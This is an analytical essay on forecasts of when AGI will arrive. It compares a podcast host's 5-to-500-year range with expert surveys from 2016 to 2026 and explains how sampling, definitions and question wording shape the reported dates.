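A range depends only on the lowest and highest answers, so as more guests answer, it tends to widen and cannot narrow.

Suppose 2 percent of experts would say 500 years. A host who interviews ten randomly chosen experts has about an 18 percent chance (1 − 0.98^10) of hearing that answer at least once. With a hundred guests, the chance rises to about 87 percent, even though the experts hold the same views in both cases. Nobody knows how many people Reese had heard from when he settled on his range, so nobody can correct the range for the number of people he asked.

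A range also leaves out everyone in the middle. Here are two invented groups of ten people and the number of years each person expects to wait for AGI:

- Group A: 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 20, 25, 30, 40, 500
- Group B: 5, 50, 100, 150, 200, 200, 250, 300, 400, 500

Estimates in both groups run from 5 to 500 years, but the median is 20 years in Group A and 200 in Group B. Nine people in Group A expect AGI within 40 years, compared with one in Group B. The mean isn't much help either, because one answer of 500 years raises Group A's mean to 67.5 years, longer than nine of its ten members expect.

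### Guests, definitions and single dates

Even a median depends on who answers. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a survey on human-level machine intelligence in 2012 and 2013. It is probably the one Bostrom quoted to Reese, with a median of 2040 or 2050. Walsh (2017) pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that 72 of the 170 respondents had attended a conference on AGI, and that this group had been the keenest to take part. Only 29 respondents were among the hundred most cited authors in AI.

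Walsh suspected that experts who did not specialise in AGI would be more cautious, so he asked a broader group about the same milestone. His medians were 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists. These are later than in the earlier survey, as he expected, though some of the difference could be due to chance or the few years between the surveys. Podcast guests are probably even less representative, since people who agree to discuss AI in public tend to have strong views about it.

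Reese's definition of AGI also adds to the spread, because it didn't specify whether the machine had to do physical work or how much it could cost to run. Two guests who agreed about the pace of AI research could give dates decades apart if one thought AGI had to do physical jobs such as plumbing and the other didn't.

A single date is ambiguous unless a probability comes with it. It might be the year by which someone thinks AGI is more likely than not, the most likely single year, or the earliest year worth worrying about. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gave a detailed scenario for the arrival of superhuman AI, and many readers took the title as a prediction. The group later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Such forecasts usually include a long tail of late dates, which makes the median later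 but doesn't change the most likely year.

### The surveys of 2016 and 2023

Another formal survey finished in June 2016, fifteen months before the launch of *Voices in AI*. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues invited the researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015 to take part. Of the 1,634 they contacted, 352 (21 percent) responded. The survey's milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

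Respondents gave probabilities instead of a single date. Some named the years by which the milestone had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of arriving, while others gave the chance of its arriving within 10, 25 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The averaged curve reached 10 percent after 9 years and 50 percent after 45 years, in about 2061. The 45-year figure, often called the median, is the median of the averaged forecast and not necessarily the middle respondent's estimate.

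The respondents disagreed widely. The averaged forecast reached a 50 percent probability after 30 years for those who took their first degree in Asia and after 74 years for those who studied in North America. Neither seniority nor citation count predicted a person's answer, so asking only the most eminent researchers would not have resolved the disagreement.

Grace and colleagues also took precautions that an interview show can't. They kept answers confidential and left the subject out of the invitation so that people with strong views about AGI would not be more likely than others to respond. They compared respondents with a random sample of nonrespondents and found only small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country of origin. But a third of respondents said they had thought only a little or very little about when such machines would arrive, and Reese's guests may well have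 thought about it more.

In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues put the question to a much larger group of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The respondents' averaged forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022.

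A group forecast can move just because different people are answering, as the LessWrong post *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* points out. Grace's sample expanded from two venues to six between the surveys. But in the journal version of the 2023 results, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported that researchers from the old and new venues had similar opinions, so the wider sample probably doesn't explain the change. In 2019, researchers also went back to a small group who had answered in 2016. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), that group's forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, a difference that could easily have been chance.

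The wording of the question changed the forecasts more than seven years of progress did. Some of the 2023 respondents answered a question about "full automation of labor", meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. Their averaged forecast reached 50 percent in 2116, which is 69 years later than the forecast for tasks. This is very odd because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, and if machines can do every task, it is hard to see which jobs would be left.

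Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, which also appeared in 2016 and 2022. They suggest that the people asked about jobs may have become more cautious because they first had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have considered when employers would adopt the machines, despite instructions not to.

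Even asking researchers for a year instead of probabilities changed their forecasts. They put a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task 17 years away when they had to name the year, but 34 years away when they had to give probabilities for fixed years. These are two ways of asking for the same information, and nobody knows which gives better forecasts.

If careful researchers with written definitions can get either 2047 or 2116, Reese could have got much of his spread by changing his question from guest to guest. The raw answers to the 2023 survey make this more plausible. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reported that the median answer for a 10 percent chance of machines doing every task was 5 years. For a 90 percent chance of automating every occupation, at least 15 percent of the answers were 500 years or more. Reese's two numbers,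 5 and 500 years, therefore both appear in one survey, attached to different questions and confidence levels. This doesn't show where Reese got them, but it means that people who say 5 and people who say 500 may disagree less than it seems.

In the raw answers, a few extreme replies also pulled the mean far above the median. Among people who named a year for a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task, the median was 20 years and the mean was 1,310. For occupations, the median was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000.

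### The June 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a more precise milestone. It regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, gives the results of a survey that ran from April 20 to May 11 that year.

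The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The comparison is with human performance in 2025, and the system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system existed. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it did.

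The median expert put the chance at 80 percent. If it happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median chance of 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

Those years assume that AGI arrives this century, so they are earlier than the years by which the panel would think AGI more likely than not to have arrived. For example, if AGI has an 80 percent chance of arriving this century, and a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2050 if it arrives this century, its overall chance of arriving by 2050 is only 40 percent. On the experts' figures, the overall chance would reach 50 percent between 2050 and 2065, though this calculation is rough because it combines medians from separate questions.

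| Survey | Milestone | 50 percent year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Every task | About 2061 | 45 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | Every occupation | About 2138 | 122 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every task | 2047 | 24 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 | 93 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, experts | Every mainly non-physical occupation, if this century | 2050 | 24 |
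| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026, superforecasters | Every mainly non-physical occupation, if this century | 2047 | 21 |

The milestones, the people asked and the method of combining their answers all differ across the table, so it doesn't show that experts learned nothing between 2023 and 2026.

Some forecasters now expect a related milestone much sooner. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The milestone covers only one occupation, so AI could reach it in 2027 and still not meet the institute's definition for years. But a gap of more than twenty years would be surprising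 if AI were doing the research by then.

### Forecasts checked against events

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI in 2050, but many of the people who make such forecasts have also made predictions about the next year or two. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd, who joined the institute's panel in August 2025, compared 18 months of these short-term predictions with what happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public were the least accurate, and that both underestimated progress. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

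Todd included his own mistakes, such as predicting that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count the two companies passed that in July.

Researchers' forecasts were even less accurate for open problems in mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts, the group behind the Grace surveys, ran a newer survey of more than a thousand researchers. According to Todd, their median estimate was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

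Some forecasts have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that one group's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual result was 40.7 percent. The group's forecasts were about 13 points too low on a test of simple computer tasks and 20 points too low on Cybench. Todd also noted that most forecasters had correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far.

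AI 2027, one of the fastest forecasts, predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, and they later revised that figure to about 75 percent. That is still an impressive result for a scenario many people dismissed as far too aggressive.

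Todd's results are a reason to suspect that the panel's AGI dates are too late, but they can't show by how much, because he scored forecasts of benchmarks, revenue and other near-term measures. Someone could underestimate how quickly AI would master mathematics problems and still be right that it will take decades to outperform professionals in every office job. Superforecasters did worst on Todd's measures, yet their median date for AGI is three years earlier than the experts'.

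Reese's tally can't be tested this way. A forecaster who gives AGI a 25 percent chance by 2039 can be scored over many forecasts, by checking whether events given a 25 percent chance happen about a quarter of the time. Reese's range of 5 to 500 years has no names or probabilities attached and would include AGI arriving in 2030 or 2400, so neither outcome would show that anyone had forecast well.

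### From disagreement to uncertainty

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. This made him wonder what the word "expert" even meant (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). The same worry applies to AGI timelines. If one expert says 10 years and another says 200, at least one is badly wrong despite their expertise.

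For a reader who can't tell which expert is right, the spread in predictions is a good reason to spread probability over a wide range of dates, but not a reason to think AGI is far away. Becoming less certain can raise the probability a reader gives to an early arrival. Someone who was sure that AGI would take between 40 and 60 years gave it no chance of arriving within 10. If that person learns that equally informed people expect it within 10 years, that probability has to go up.

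A wide range also doesn't make every date in it equally likely. If AGI were equally likely to arrive in any year from 5 to 500 years away, the halfway point would be about 250 years, and the chance that it arrives within 24 years would be less than 4 percent. In the averaged forecast for tasks in 2023, that chance was 50 percent. Nothing Reese reported supports treating the years as equally likely, and the surveys are strong evidence against it.

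Experts can also give the same date even when each is very uncertain about it. Ten people could all say 40 years while each privately thinks that AGI might take anywhere from 5 to 500, and an interviewer who collected single dates would find no spread. They could also name ten different dates and each be quite sure. The 2023 survey found both disagreement among experts and uncertainty within individual forecasts. For automation of all tasks or occupations by 2048, Adamczewski calculated that the middle half of experts gave chances from 1 to 60 percent. The median expert put the chance at 20 percent by 2048 and 80 percent by 2103, so even a single typical forecast covered more than half a century.

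Experts may not realise how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how much their view of timing differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44 percent said "not much" and only 10 percent said "a lot".

### What long interviews add

Adamczewski's figures are also the best defence of Reese's tally. Reese told his audience that people who think seriously about AGI disagree enormously about when it will arrive, and a much larger survey found the same thing. News reports that give 2047 as the date experts expect leave out this disagreement and the later date respondents gave when asked about occupations. In that respect, Reese's vague range is less misleading than a precise median on its own.

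Interviews also record reasons that a questionnaire can miss. Yoshua Bengio, for example, gave scenarios of ten and a hundred years, depending on whether existing concepts were enough. A forecast based on that reasoning might have one peak at the early date and another much later. The curve that Grace and colleagues fitted to each person's answers can have only one peak, so it would merge the two possibilities and lose the most useful part of his answer.

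This advantage is smaller than it used to be. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts in the panel's first three surveys, and spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey. That is not much less than an hour with Reese, and their reasons come with probabilities. But nobody can ask a follow-up question on a written form, and listeners learned only from Reese's follow-up that Jeff Dean's twenty or thirty years might not be an AGI date.
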